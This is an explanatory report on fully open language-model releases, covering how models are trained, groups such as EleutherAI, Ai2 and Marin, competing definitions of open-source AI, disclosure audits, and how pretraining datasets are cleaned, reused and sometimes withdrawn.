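# Open publication of large AI training runs and datasets, and its effect on the spread of capabilities

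## How a large language model is made, and which groups publish the process

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It makes its predictions using a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Developers find good values for these by running the program over an enormous body of writing and correcting its predictions a little at a time. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep this process private. They sell access to the finished model, or in some cases let anyone download it, but hold back the training text and code. A smaller number of groups, mostly nonprofits and universities, also publish the training text, the code, the logs, partly trained versions of the model and sometimes the attempts that failed.

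Material that helps outside safety researchers see how a model came to behave as it does may also help other developers build one, which would spread the ability to build such models to more people (capability diffusion). How much it helps depends on what a group publishes. If a group publishes a model, other people can run it. If it publishes the recipe (the data proportions, architecture, settings and order of steps), they can repeat the work. If it works in public during a training run, they can watch the decisions and mistakes as they happen. Many groups do only one of these.

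### From raw text to a finished model

A small, recent case is the easiest to follow. On November 30, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released five small models called Olmicro, along with their data, code and evaluation results. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* gives the numbers for the largest, which has 2.7 billion parameters.

Developers start with a corpus of web pages, computer code, scientific papers and other text, which they clean, strip of duplicates and mix in chosen proportions. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the 2.7-billion-parameter model processed 5.07 trillion tokens, or roughly 3.8 trillion words.

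The parameters start out as random numbers. At each step, the computers feed the model a batch of passages, and at every position in them the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss measures how wrong these predictions were. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, the loss at that position is −ln *p*, and the model's loss is the average over many positions. The loss at a position is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave it one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. An algorithm then works out, for every parameter, which way a small change would lower the loss, and adjusts each parameter slightly in that direction.

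Pretraining repeats that step many thousands of times. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. The training produces useful abilities because a model can only get better at continuing a chemistry paper or a computer program by learning some chemistry or programming. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant.

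Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume a long run after a crash. Published checkpoints also let outside researchers find the point at which an ability appears, or restart training from the middle with different data and see what changes. Ai2 saved most of the Olmicro checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps and published 1,707 of them across the five model sizes.

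Recent recipes usually add two shorter training stages before the base model is finished. Olmicro's midtraining stage used 100 billion tokens of curated text, and the next stage used another 100 billion to extend the model's maximum input to about 64,000 tokens. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes the same sequence for Olmo 3, the larger model family that Ai2 released in November 2025.

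Post-training turns the base model into something people would want to use, and Olmo 3 is the better illustration of it. Ai2 made an Instruct version, which gives short direct answers, and a Think version, which reasons at length before answering. Both went through the same kinds of training in the same order:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers;
- preference training, in which it sees pairs of answers and shifts towards the better one;
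- reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts.

Ai2 also made an RL Zero version by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, as a controlled experiment for researchers. Reinforcement learning can take a long time. For Olmo 3.1, a December 2025 update to *Olmo 3*, Ai2 ran it for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic.

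According to *Olmo 3*, a post in Interconnects, the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2, the Instruct and Think post-training recipes use distillation from other leading models, some open and some closed. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. So even a release with all its data and code public can depend on a model whose training process is secret.

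Before the final run, developers try out data mixes and settings on many small models. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports, based on the institute's internal research, that this exploratory work makes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. The small trials are worth the money because their results often carry over to larger models. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the score of the fifth to within 0.3 points.

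### How big a run is

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A simple rule gives the total closely enough for most purposes:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or 4. For the largest Olmicro model, the rule gives 6 × 2.7 billion × 5.07 trillion, or about 8 × 10²² FLOP.

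That figure is consistent with the hardware. Ai2 trained the model in about a week on 16 machines with eight GPUs each, which works out to roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. The smallest model, with 275 million parameters, took one machine about a day, and the same calculation gives the same speed.

"Active" is in the rule because many newer models are mixtures of experts. Such a model holds a large number of parameters in separate blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Marin, an open project that comes up again below, is training a model with 535 billion parameters in total but only 23 billion active for any one token, on 18 trillion tokens. The rule counts the 23 billion and arrives at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some thirty times the Olmicro run. (It is an estimate in every case. It leaves out part of the work of relating distant tokens to each other, and it says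 nothing about the trial runs. It also fits reinforcement learning badly, since there the model spends much of the compute generating its own attempts.)

### The groups that publish

In this report, a research collective is a nonprofit, academic or volunteer group whose purpose is to publish. Some companies publish much the same material, and Nvidia is the main one. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) places Nvidia's Nemotron models between open weights and open source, because the company releases a good amount of the training data but not all of it. AMD, Nvidia's rival in chips, released weights, data and code for a small model of its own, Instella, in 2025. Both firms sell the hardware that other people train on, so they have a commercial reason to make training easier. Hugging Face is also a company, but it is included here because its main business is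 the website where nearly all of these groups put their models and data.

The history begins in July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up EleutherAI, a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had just described but kept closed. The members were mostly software engineers and hobbyists. They never trained a model that large, but they published a large corpus, the Pile, at the end of 2020, and then a series of models. The biggest, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters and was the largest English-language model the public could download when it came out in early 2022.

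EleutherAI's working methods were more unusual than its models. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe a lab that held nearly all its discussion, including half-formed guesses and negative results, in channels anyone could join and search. They acknowledge that volunteers drifted away from projects or delivered late, and that other labs could take an idea from the server and publish it first. They contrast their practice with that of two other groups of the time. BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, used an invitation-only Slack. LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes datasets of captioned images, did much of its research on a second, private server. Although BigScience worked less openly than EleutherAI, it was the group that reached the scale of GPT-3. It trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters,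 on a French public supercomputer and released it in July 2022.

From 2023, the emphasis shifted from having a large model to having one that researchers could study. EleutherAI incorporated as a nonprofit early that year and released Pythia, a family of models in many sizes, with all their checkpoints and the order of their training data. Olmicro is a deliberate successor to Pythia. LLM360, which a university in Abu Dhabi started with two companies, followed in December 2023 with models that came with their data, code and checkpoints. Ai2 released OLMo 7B in February 2024. Axios' *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model* (2024) reported that the release included the full training data and the pretraining code, and that AMD, Databricks, Harvard and the University of Washington supported the work. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 and Ai2's OLMo 2 came out that autumn.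 In September 2025, the Swiss AI Initiative, under the two federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne, released Apertus, trained on a national supercomputer.

Marin has taken EleutherAI's practice of working in public the furthest. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project at Stanford in 2024. All of its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a nonprofit co-founded that same year by the investor David Siegel. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) traces Marin's growth from an 8-billion-parameter model to the current run, which it calls the largest open and live training run in history.

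### Who pays

Almost none of these groups owns the computers it needs. EleutherAI trained on donated computer time, and Phang and colleagues thank donors including the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, Google's TPU Research Cloud and the start-up Stability AI. Marin also relied on chips donated by Google until 2026. The compute for Marin's 535-billion-parameter run is a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang.

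Ai2 has the largest single award. Ai2 (2025) announced $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from Nvidia over five years for open models that serve scientific research, with four universities as partners. The award paid for a cluster outside Austin that came online in May 2026. Publication also needs outside support, because a run with hundreds of checkpoints takes up a lot of disk space. Ai2 (2026) reported in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage, to nearly two petabytes.

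Nvidia or its chief executive supports both the Ai2 cluster and the Marin run, and Nvidia makes Nemotron itself. All three therefore depend heavily on one company's goodwill. Public funding is the obvious alternative, and BLOOM and Apertus show that it can work, but it is subject to politics. The NSF award, for example, came as part of the White House's AI Action Plan.

Ai2 has lost senior staff, who are harder to replace than chips. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and its chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, both left in March 2026. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." He said the board has to weigh whether trying to keep pace is the best use of philanthropic money. Much of that money comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, an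 Allen family entity. Hilf added that every programme planned for 2026 had full funding, but this assurance did not cover later years. By May, GeekWire described Ai2 as trying to recover after losing its chief executive and some of its top researchers to Microsoft.

Lambert left Ai2 in the same year. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, he writes warmly about the institute and mentions a "rebuild" there. He is more pessimistic about the field, writing that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind the leading labs as they have ever been, and are falling further behind.

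The evidence suggests that Ai2 will go on training Olmo models from scratch, rather than start from another developer's open weights and work only on the later stages. Hilf said in March that work on Olmo would continue. In an interview with Ai2 (2026), the interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said that open models "remain fundamental" and that teams were starting on the next generation. Iz Beltagy, an original member of the Olmo team who has returned to lead its research, listed "scaled pretraining" among the plans when the new cluster opened.

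Plans are weak evidence, though, and better evidence came in the autumn. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents new Ai2 software for training mixtures of experts with up to trillions of parameters, and calls it one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo. An institute that meant only to adapt other people's models would have little use for such software. Two months later, Ai2 released Olmicro, which it pretrained itself. It is unclear how large Ai2's future models will be. The largest Olmicro model has less than a tenth of the parameters of the largest Olmo 3, and having software that can handle a trillion parameters does not mean Ai2 can afford the chips to train a model of that size.

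## What counts as fully open

Ai2 and Meta both call their language models open source. Anyone can download Ai2's Olmo models or Meta's Llama models, but only Ai2 also publishes the text it trained on. According to the European Open Source AI Index, very little of Llama is open except the weights (the trained parameters), which are the hardest part to interpret.

In an open-weights release, the developer lets people download the finished model but keeps some or all of the training data and code private. An outsider with suitable hardware can run the model, examine its internals and train it further on new examples, but cannot repeat the original training or search the corpus to check whether the model was trained on a particular text. Licence terms are separate from what is released, and some developers let people download a model but forbid commercial use.

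A fully open release adds the training data, the code and usually checkpoints and logs. An outsider can use these to retrain the model from the beginning or from a checkpoint. Ai2 calculates that renting the hardware to train its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model would cost $2.75 million, so most people will study the data and checkpoints instead of repeating the run.

Open development means publishing plans, experiments and logs, including failures, while the work is going on. Outsiders can then follow the decisions and argue for different ones while the developer can still change course. A release can be fully open without this. Ai2 released Olmo 3's data and logs with the finished models, after the choices behind them were settled. Marin publishes during the run as well as after it.

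### What Ai2 released with Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a good example of a complete release. It comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 published the data for every stage of training.

| Stage | Data that Ai2 released |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix, about 6 trillion tokens; the 9-trillion-token pool behind it; a 150-billion-token sample |
| Midtraining | Dolmino Mix, 100 billion tokens; a 2-trillion-token pool; a 10-billion-token sample |
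| Long-context extension | Longmino Mix, from which the smaller model trained on 50 billion tokens and the larger on 100 billion; a 640-billion-token pool |
| Post-training, Think | Example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement-learning tasks, in separate sets for the two sizes |
| Post-training, Instruct | Example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement-learning tasks |
| Post-training, RL Zero | Reinforcement-learning tasks in mathematics, code and instruction following, and a general mix |

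A mix is the text the model trained on, including any passages Ai2 deliberately repeated, so anyone who wants to repeat the run needs it. A pool is the larger stock of cleaned text from which Ai2 drew the mix, so anyone who thinks Ai2 chose badly can make a different selection from it. The samples are for people who want to try out an idea on a small budget.

Ai2 also released all the intermediate checkpoints from base-model training, the final model from each stage, and training logs for both sizes. The code includes separate packages for pretraining and post-training, tools for cleaning, deduplicating and mixing text, a suite of evaluations, and a program that searches the training data for test questions.

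Other developers use "fully open" for releases that include somewhat less. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from AMD and uses Ai2's term "model flow" for the release. The release includes the data mixtures, code and settings, but the report lists only six checkpoints, one for each major stage. Researchers can use these to compare the stages, but not to find the point within pretraining at which an ability appeared.

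### Three yardsticks

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. In October 2024, after two years of consultation, it released version 1.0 of a definition for AI. According to InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024), the definition covers systems that people can freely use, study, modify and share. The developer must publish the parameters and code, but can describe any data it cannot share. OSI also requires "data information", a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must list all public and third-party data and explain where to get them.

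*The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2025), from the Linux Foundation's AI arm, LF AI & Data, sorts releases into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", covers the architecture, the final parameters and basic documentation. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, along with the evaluation data. Class I, "Open Science", also requires the training datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper. The Olmo 3 release appears to include all of these.

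Even the top class is less strict about licences than about files. The framework accepts datasets under any licence or none, according to a copy of its requirements posted by a participant in the OSI forum thread *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*. A developer can therefore reach Class I with data that others can read but may not have the right to reuse.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, scores models on openness instead of sorting them into classes. Its *Openness Index Specification V1.0* awards up to 18 points and converts the total to a score out of 100. Six points are for availability, meaning whether people can download the weights and how permissive the licence is. The other twelve are for transparency, with up to three each for access to the data, the data's licence, disclosure of methods, and training code.

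In Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, Olmo 3 and Apertus 70B share the top score of 89 with several others. They lose two points because their data licences require attribution and none for withholding text, so a model can score 89 even if its developer publishes everything. Rankings also vary with the criteria. The European Open Source AI Index, which counts documentation and forms of access in more detail, lists Apertus above Olmo 3.

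### Is a description of the data enough?

The main disagreement concerns text that a developer may lawfully train on but may not pass on to others. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) thinks a good description of such text should be enough, mostly for legal reasons. OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* points out that privacy law, database rights and trade secrets, as well as copyright, can prevent a developer from sharing a dataset. A developer who distributes a large corpus internationally has to deal with all of them.

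An article on All Things Open, a site about open-source software, gives the example of the EU's exceptions for text and data mining, which allow developers to train on copyrighted works but not to redistribute them. If open-source status required publishing the training data, a developer could comply with EU law and still not qualify. Nobody could build an open-source model on medical records either, while closed developers would continue to use both kinds of material. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. OSI also notes that its software definition makes exact reproduction possible without requiring it, and sees no reason to be stricter with AI.

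Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* summarises the critics' reply that without the full data nobody can properly reproduce a model, see what went into it or check that it is secure. This objection has force because the description comes from the developer. An outsider who has only the description cannot compare it with the training data or search that data for private information, copies of test questions or passages that an attacker planted.

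How much the missing text matters depends on what an outsider wants to do. Someone building a similar model can often use a careful description to find comparable text, but an auditor needs the text itself. OSI's definition is a reasonable standard for builders, but a model can meet it even when auditors can't see the text most likely to contain problems.

Some who endorse the stricter standard also allow exceptions. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has adopted the framework's Class I as its standard, but its *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) describes the data requirement as the training data "or a thoroughly documented, auditable account of it". Accepting such an account in place of the data brings HAI's standard much closer to OSI's.

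### Models near the boundary

Artificial Analysis gives Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 two out of three points for data access, the mark for a developer that describes all its sources and releases more than a trillion tokens of pretraining text but withholds some. The model's total score was 67 when the index launched (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The newer Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 83, also with two points for data.

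The improvement came from one component point for a more permissive licence on the weights and two for more complete training code. The total can therefore rise by 16 without any change in how far outsiders can inspect the corpus. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in May that Nvidia would use the foundation's permissive OpenMDW-1.1 licence for future Nemotron releases.

Nemotron falls short of Class I because Nvidia withholds some of the datasets. Whether it meets OSI's definition depends on the reason, since OSI makes an exception for data that a developer cannot share but not for data that it chooses not to share.

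The consortium behind Soofi S, a German-English model trained in 2026 with money from Germany's economics ministry, withholds much less. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) lists every data source and its token count. Other groups had already published nearly all of the text. The exception is Genios, a commercially licensed collection of 916 German newspaper and trade-press archives, which made up 1.3% of the first training phase. The team describes it with statistics but does not release the articles.

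Droste and colleagues fairly conclude that their own model, Soofi S, meets OSI's definition but fails a stricter European proposal, which would require developers to be free to redistribute every training token. Someone who wants to train a similar model can do without the missing 1.3%, but it contains 193 million press articles, and a publisher who suspects that the model has memorised its work would want to search that part. The index doesn't capture how little is missing, because it has no score between substantial and full sharing. Soofi S would probably get the same two points for data as Nemotron.

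In Apertus 1.5, the 2026 update to the Swiss model, the restriction is on the weights. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the training datasets are public and identifies the version and licence of each. It lists five kinds of openness: weights, data, code, recipes and values. "Values" means a published charter of the principles the team trained the model to follow. The weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, one of the most permissive in common use, but people who download them from Hugging Face must first accept an acceptable-use policy. The team also uses this step to reach deployers with updates.

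Requiring users to agree to a policy first makes Apertus 1.5 slightly less available, but no less transparent. The Apache licence allows anyone who has the weights to pass them on, and the requirement does not prevent outsiders from studying the data or repeating the training. A purist could still object that people are not free to use a model under this condition. Nemotron falls short on transparency rather than availability, so calling both "partly open" would hide the difference.

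### What developers disclose in practice

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examines how much developers tell the public about pretraining. Its October 2026 audit covers 41 model entries in 17 families, where an entry is one release or several sizes that share documentation. Islam and Zaman classify 27 entries as open-weights and 14 as "open source/reproducible", a group that includes Pythia, BLOOM, OLMo, Apertus and Marin.

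They scored each entry on 24 yes-or-no criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers use to assess AI companies. Fifteen criteria cover where the data came from, how the developer processed it and what it contains. Four cover computing and three cover training methods. The last two cover whether the model derives from an earlier one and how far its training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both authors checked every one against the documents. The second checker could see the first one's decisions, so the audit doesn't independently measure how reliable the scoring is.

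The reproducible group averaged 16.07 points out of 24, and the open-weights group averaged 5.19. The lowest score in the reproducible group was 14, for BLOOM, and the highest in the open-weights group was 10.

Islam and Zaman point out that part of this gap follows from how they defined the groups. They called a model reproducible if its developer provided substantial access to the training code and to the data, or to information that would let others reproduce it. Of the 24 criteria, one awards a point for training code and another awards a point for data that outsiders can obtain. All 14 reproducible entries got both points and none of the other 27 got either, which accounts for 2 points of the 10.9-point gap.

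Their tables suggest that another 3.7 points come from four criteria on customer data and licensed data. A developer can earn these points by stating that it used neither, which is easy for a project that trains only on public text. A company that used such data would have to identify the sources and explain, for example, what it paid. So more than half of the gap reflects the kinds of project in each group. The rest of the gap is more informative. For example, all 14 reproducible entries fully described their data processing methods, compared with 10 of the 27 open-weights entries.

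Developers that publish their data don't necessarily report everything about it. None of the 14 reproducible entries gave the share of each language in the detail that the criterion requires, although outsiders could work it out from the corpus. None of the 41 entries reported the overlap between training data and tests for every evaluation, and none got credit for naming an independent party with access to the data. The lack of a named party hardly matters for a fully open model, since anyone can inspect the data. Giving an outside auditor access would be an obvious compromise for a developer with text it cannot publish, but no open-weights developer in the sample had documented doing so.

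Islam and Zaman also compared 24 pairs of successive releases from ten families. In 38 cases a later release failed a criterion that its predecessor had met, and in 28 cases it met one that its predecessor had failed. Total scores fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The net decline comes entirely from the open-weights families, such as DeepSeek, which went from 6 points to 3 over six releases. The four pairs from fully open projects had five losses and five gains.

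The auditors accepted an old description only if the developer had stated that it still applied, so some losses may have occurred because the developer left out that statement, not because it removed anything.

OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but not on all the same points. Olmo 3 gained credit for its disclosures on web crawling, the subject areas in the corpus and the training hardware. It lost credit on the compute used in the final run, the supplier of the computers and the model's dependence on earlier models. The loss on compute matters little, because readers can work out the compute, but not the supplier, from what Ai2 published. Ai2 gives the larger model's size and the number of tokens, and the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens turns these into about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

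### Landay's case against stopping at the weights

James Landay, the director of Stanford HAI, thinks the public debate accepts too low a standard of openness. In August 2026, after Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies had warned Washington in a letter against restricting open-weights models, he told HAI that he agreed with the instinct behind the letter. People can run such models on their own machines and keep their data private. But he called this "open distribution" and "not an open model," because users still cannot see how the developer made the model or why it behaves as it does.

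Landay argues that this rules out whole lines of research. Without the data, nobody outside the company can study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different groups. He adds that the main architectural advances in modern AI, such as the transformer and mixtures of experts, came from published research that others could examine and build on.

Open-weights developers can fairly reply that those ideas spread through papers describing a method, and that they publish such papers too. Artificial Analysis gives the Chinese open-weights model GLM-4.5 full marks for disclosing its methods. For AMD's fully open Instella-MoE, Liu and colleagues took the attention design and the way of balancing work between experts from DeepSeek's reports.

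The developer could also point out that fully open projects rely on open-weights models. For Olmo 3's preference training, Ai2 used answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B as the better examples and answers from a much smaller Qwen3 model as the worse ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weights ones in performance, and a hospital or a small company that wants a capable model on its own servers may never need the training data. If the law or a contract prevents a developer from sharing its data, the realistic alternative to releasing only the weights may be releasing nothing.

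These are good reasons to publish weights when a developer can publish nothing more, but they do not answer Landay's point about research. Ai2 cites experiments in which meaningless rewards during reinforcement learning improved a model about as much as correct ones did. One suspected cause is that the model had already seen the test questions in training. Researchers who work with Qwen cannot confirm or rule this out, because Alibaba has not published the training data. Ai2 built the RL Zero version of Olmo 3 partly for this kind of experiment, and removed any reinforcement-learning tasks that overlapped with the earlier training text. Doing so required access to that text, which anyone can download to check the result.

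## Published datasets: how they are built, reused and withdrawn

About three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that anyone could already download. Dolma 3, the corpus Ai2 published, therefore gave other developers little web text that they could not have collected themselves. It was valuable because Ai2 had decided which pages to keep, turned them into clean text and worked out how often a model should train on each kind.

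Ai2 began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots and kept fewer than 4% of them for its dataset.

| Step in cleaning the web text for Dolma 3 | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Start | 252.6 billion |
| Drop spam, adult sites, garbled pages, very short or long pages, and pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Drop exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Drop near-copies | 9.8 billion |
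| Cut out passages that recur across documents | 9.7 billion |

Discarding so much text improves the model even when training then repeats the remainder several times. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared ten passes over a heavily filtered web corpus with one pass over the original collection, which was ten times larger. Both models processed the same number of tokens. The model trained on the filtered corpus performed better, provided the researchers adjusted a training setting to suit the repetition.

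### From web pages to clean text

A saved web page consists largely of menus, advertisements and formatting code, so the developer first has to extract the text. Mistakes at this stage can permanently damage the data. For example, ordinary extraction tools collapse the spaces at the start of a line, which are part of the program in Python. Nvidia therefore used a separate method for web pages that contain code. Droste and colleagues trained Soofi S on the resulting dataset, which was the largest source of code in the first phase of training.

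PDFs need different treatment because they record where each letter sits on the page but often not the reading order. Ai2 collected 238 million academic PDFs and transcribed them with olmOCR, a model that reads page images. Ai2 also removed documents, such as bank statements, that tied private details to a named person. After all the filtering, 108 million documents remained.

Deduplication comes next. Copies waste computing time, and a model that sees a passage many times is more likely to memorise it. Exact copies are easy to find, since identical texts produce identical digital fingerprints. Near-copies are harder. A hundred news sites may print the same agency story under different headers. To catch these, developers break each document into short overlapping runs of words and compare the sets. If A and B are the sets for two documents, their similarity is

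|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. Nobody can compare ten billion documents pair by pair. A method called MinHash gets round this by storing a short list of numbers for each document, calculated so that the chance of two documents agreeing on any one number equals their similarity. The software then looks closely only at documents whose lists partly match.

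### Marin's pipeline

Marin starts from datasets that other groups have already cleaned. Its software, Datakit, turned 152 of them into the corpus for the project's most recent large run. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, gives the starting size as 18.71 billion documents, or 25.25 trillion tokens. (Recent open-weights models, by Held's account, train on 15 to 40 trillion.)

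Datakit searched the whole collection for duplicates and removed 2.33 billion documents, or 12% of the total. These held 2.13 trillion tokens, only 8% of the text, so the copies were shorter than average. Ai2 had discarded three quarters of its web documents at the same stage. Marin removed a much smaller share, presumably because the publishers had already removed the copies within each dataset. Much of the overlap between datasets remained, since many of them draw on the same Common Crawl pages.

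The next step removes benchmark answers. A model trained on the answers to a test scores higher without being any better at the subject, and its developer may be misled about what worked. Held warns that even a file marked as training data can contain a benchmark's test questions. Datakit deletes any document that shares a run of 13 words with a benchmark. This removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the total. Exact matching usually misses questions that have been paraphrased or translated.

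Datakit then sorts the remaining 23.1 trillion tokens into 200 groups by topic and quality. One model groups documents with similar content into 40 topics, without a predefined list. Another, trained on scored examples, puts each document in one of five quality bands, with separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics.

"Quality" in this context means resemblance to examples the developer chose. For Dolma 3, Ai2 trained its scorer to distinguish ordinary web text from chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum. Such a scorer is good at finding text that helps a model answer questions, but it may well give a low score to even a well-written diary or parish history.

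Finally, the developer has to decide how much to take from each group. If a group holds *n* tokens and makes up a share *w* of a run of *T* tokens, then

passes over the group = *w* × *T* / *n*

If 1% of the tokens in an 18-trillion-token training run come from a group of 50 billion tokens, the run goes through that group 3.6 times. Repetition helps less after a while, and Ai2 allowed at most seven passes over its best web text.

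Marin chose the shares of the 200 groups by experiment. The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different proportions, about five per group, which is also Ai2's rule of thumb. They then fitted a regression to the test results, giving a formula that estimates benchmark scores from the shares, so they could search for the best proportions without training a model on every candidate. Such trials can take very little compute. Each of Ai2's trained a 30-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, using about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a thousand of them would need roughly a two-thousandth of the compute of the larger Olmo 3 run.

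The best mix depends on the tests used to judge it, though. Ai2 got different mixes when it gave more weight to mathematics, programming or general questions. Its optimised mix of web topics improved average performance but made performance slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks. The published proportions may therefore not suit a developer with other priorities. Marin has released the code and the data from its small runs, so such a developer could refit the formula for any benchmark Marin measured without having to do the thousand runs.

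### Who supplies the text, and who reuses it

Fewer groups do this work than the figure of 152 datasets suggests. Most of Marin's tokens come from a few large collections by Ai2, Nvidia, Hugging Face and the EU's High Performance Language Technologies project. These publishers drew on public archives such as Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and Software Heritage, which preserves source code. The rest of the list consists of many small, specialised sets, such as mathematics problems and digitised books.

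Soofi S, the German-English model, relies even more heavily on one supplier. Nvidia's Nemotron datasets make up about four fifths of the first training phase, counting repeats, according to token counts from Droste and colleagues. The team added PDFs from Dolma 3 and text from two of Hugging Face's "Fine" corpora, FinePDFs and FineWiki. (The best known of that family is FineWeb, a filtered selection of Common Crawl.) Good German text was so scarce that the team trained on one collection more than eight times.

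Soofi S also copies the architecture of an Nvidia model, Nemotron 3 Nano, so comparing the two gives an estimate of what the team's own choice of data added. Soofi S scores 4.6 points higher on the German benchmarks and 0.6 points higher on the English ones. The consortium had a particular interest in German, and because it could take most of its English text and code ready-made, it could concentrate on the German data that nobody else had prepared. Even with free data, the training run took about 253,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.

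A good corpus does not guarantee a capable model. Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) used Dolma 3 Mix in *SwaFlow* to study an experimental kind of language model that recovers text from random noise instead of predicting one token at a time. Their final 3.7-billion-parameter model averages 43% on six multiple-choice tests where guessing would get 37.5%. An ordinary model with 161 million parameters, trained on the same corpus for half as long, averages 48%.

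Oba and colleagues used the Dolma 3 corpus as a control. They trained all their models on the same documents in the same order, so any difference between an experimental model and its ordinary counterpart comes from the method. Anyone can also regenerate that order and list the documents used to train a given checkpoint. A count of models that reuse Dolma 3 would include all of these models, though most are of no practical use to anyone who wants a chatbot.

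The Pile, which EleutherAI released in 2020, has the longest record of reuse. According to EleutherAI's 2025 blog post *The Common Pile v0.1*, the developers of RWKV and Mamba, two alternatives to the transformer architecture, used the Pile as a common standard for comparing performance. Bloomberg combined it with its own financial archive to train BloombergGPT in 2023, and Meta's paper on the first Llama lists one part of the Pile among the model's training sources. In 2024, Anthropic confirmed to Proof News that it had used the Pile in training Claude.

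These cases show that the Pile saved companies some work, but not that they would have failed without it, since a firm that can pay for a large training run can also pay to clean web pages. How much time the Pile saved them is unknown.

The known list is also incomplete. EleutherAI writes that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to describe their pretraining data in some detail but stopped as the lawsuits mounted. Mozilla (2025) republished its observation from the previous year that developers now almost never share their pretraining datasets or even describe them. Reuse by open projects is easy to trace, but reuse by closed companies mostly comes to light through journalists and courts, so any tally will undercount it.

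Errors in a dataset also carry over into datasets built from it. When Ai2 checked the midtraining data for Olmo 3, it found that much of the leaked benchmark material came from existing public collections, including Nemotron, and that some of the leaks were complete test or validation sets. Developers who reuse such a collection copy the leaked material too, unless they run their own check.

### Material that should not have been there

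One of the Pile's 22 sources was Books3, the text of about 197,000 books from a pirate library called Bibliotik. EleutherAI named the origin in the paper that introduced the Pile, but few authors knew about Books3 until 2023, when The Atlantic published an analysis of whose books it contained. After the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, complained, the site hosting the file took it down, and Hugging Face disabled its copy later that year. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites the Pile's takedown under US copyright law as an example of why developers struggle to share the unlicensed text they train on.

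The Pile also contained subtitles from 173,536 YouTube videos. Proof News reported in July 2024 that Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce and Anthropic had trained on it. Proof News also built a search tool so that video makers, many of whom had never heard of the Pile, could look for their own work.

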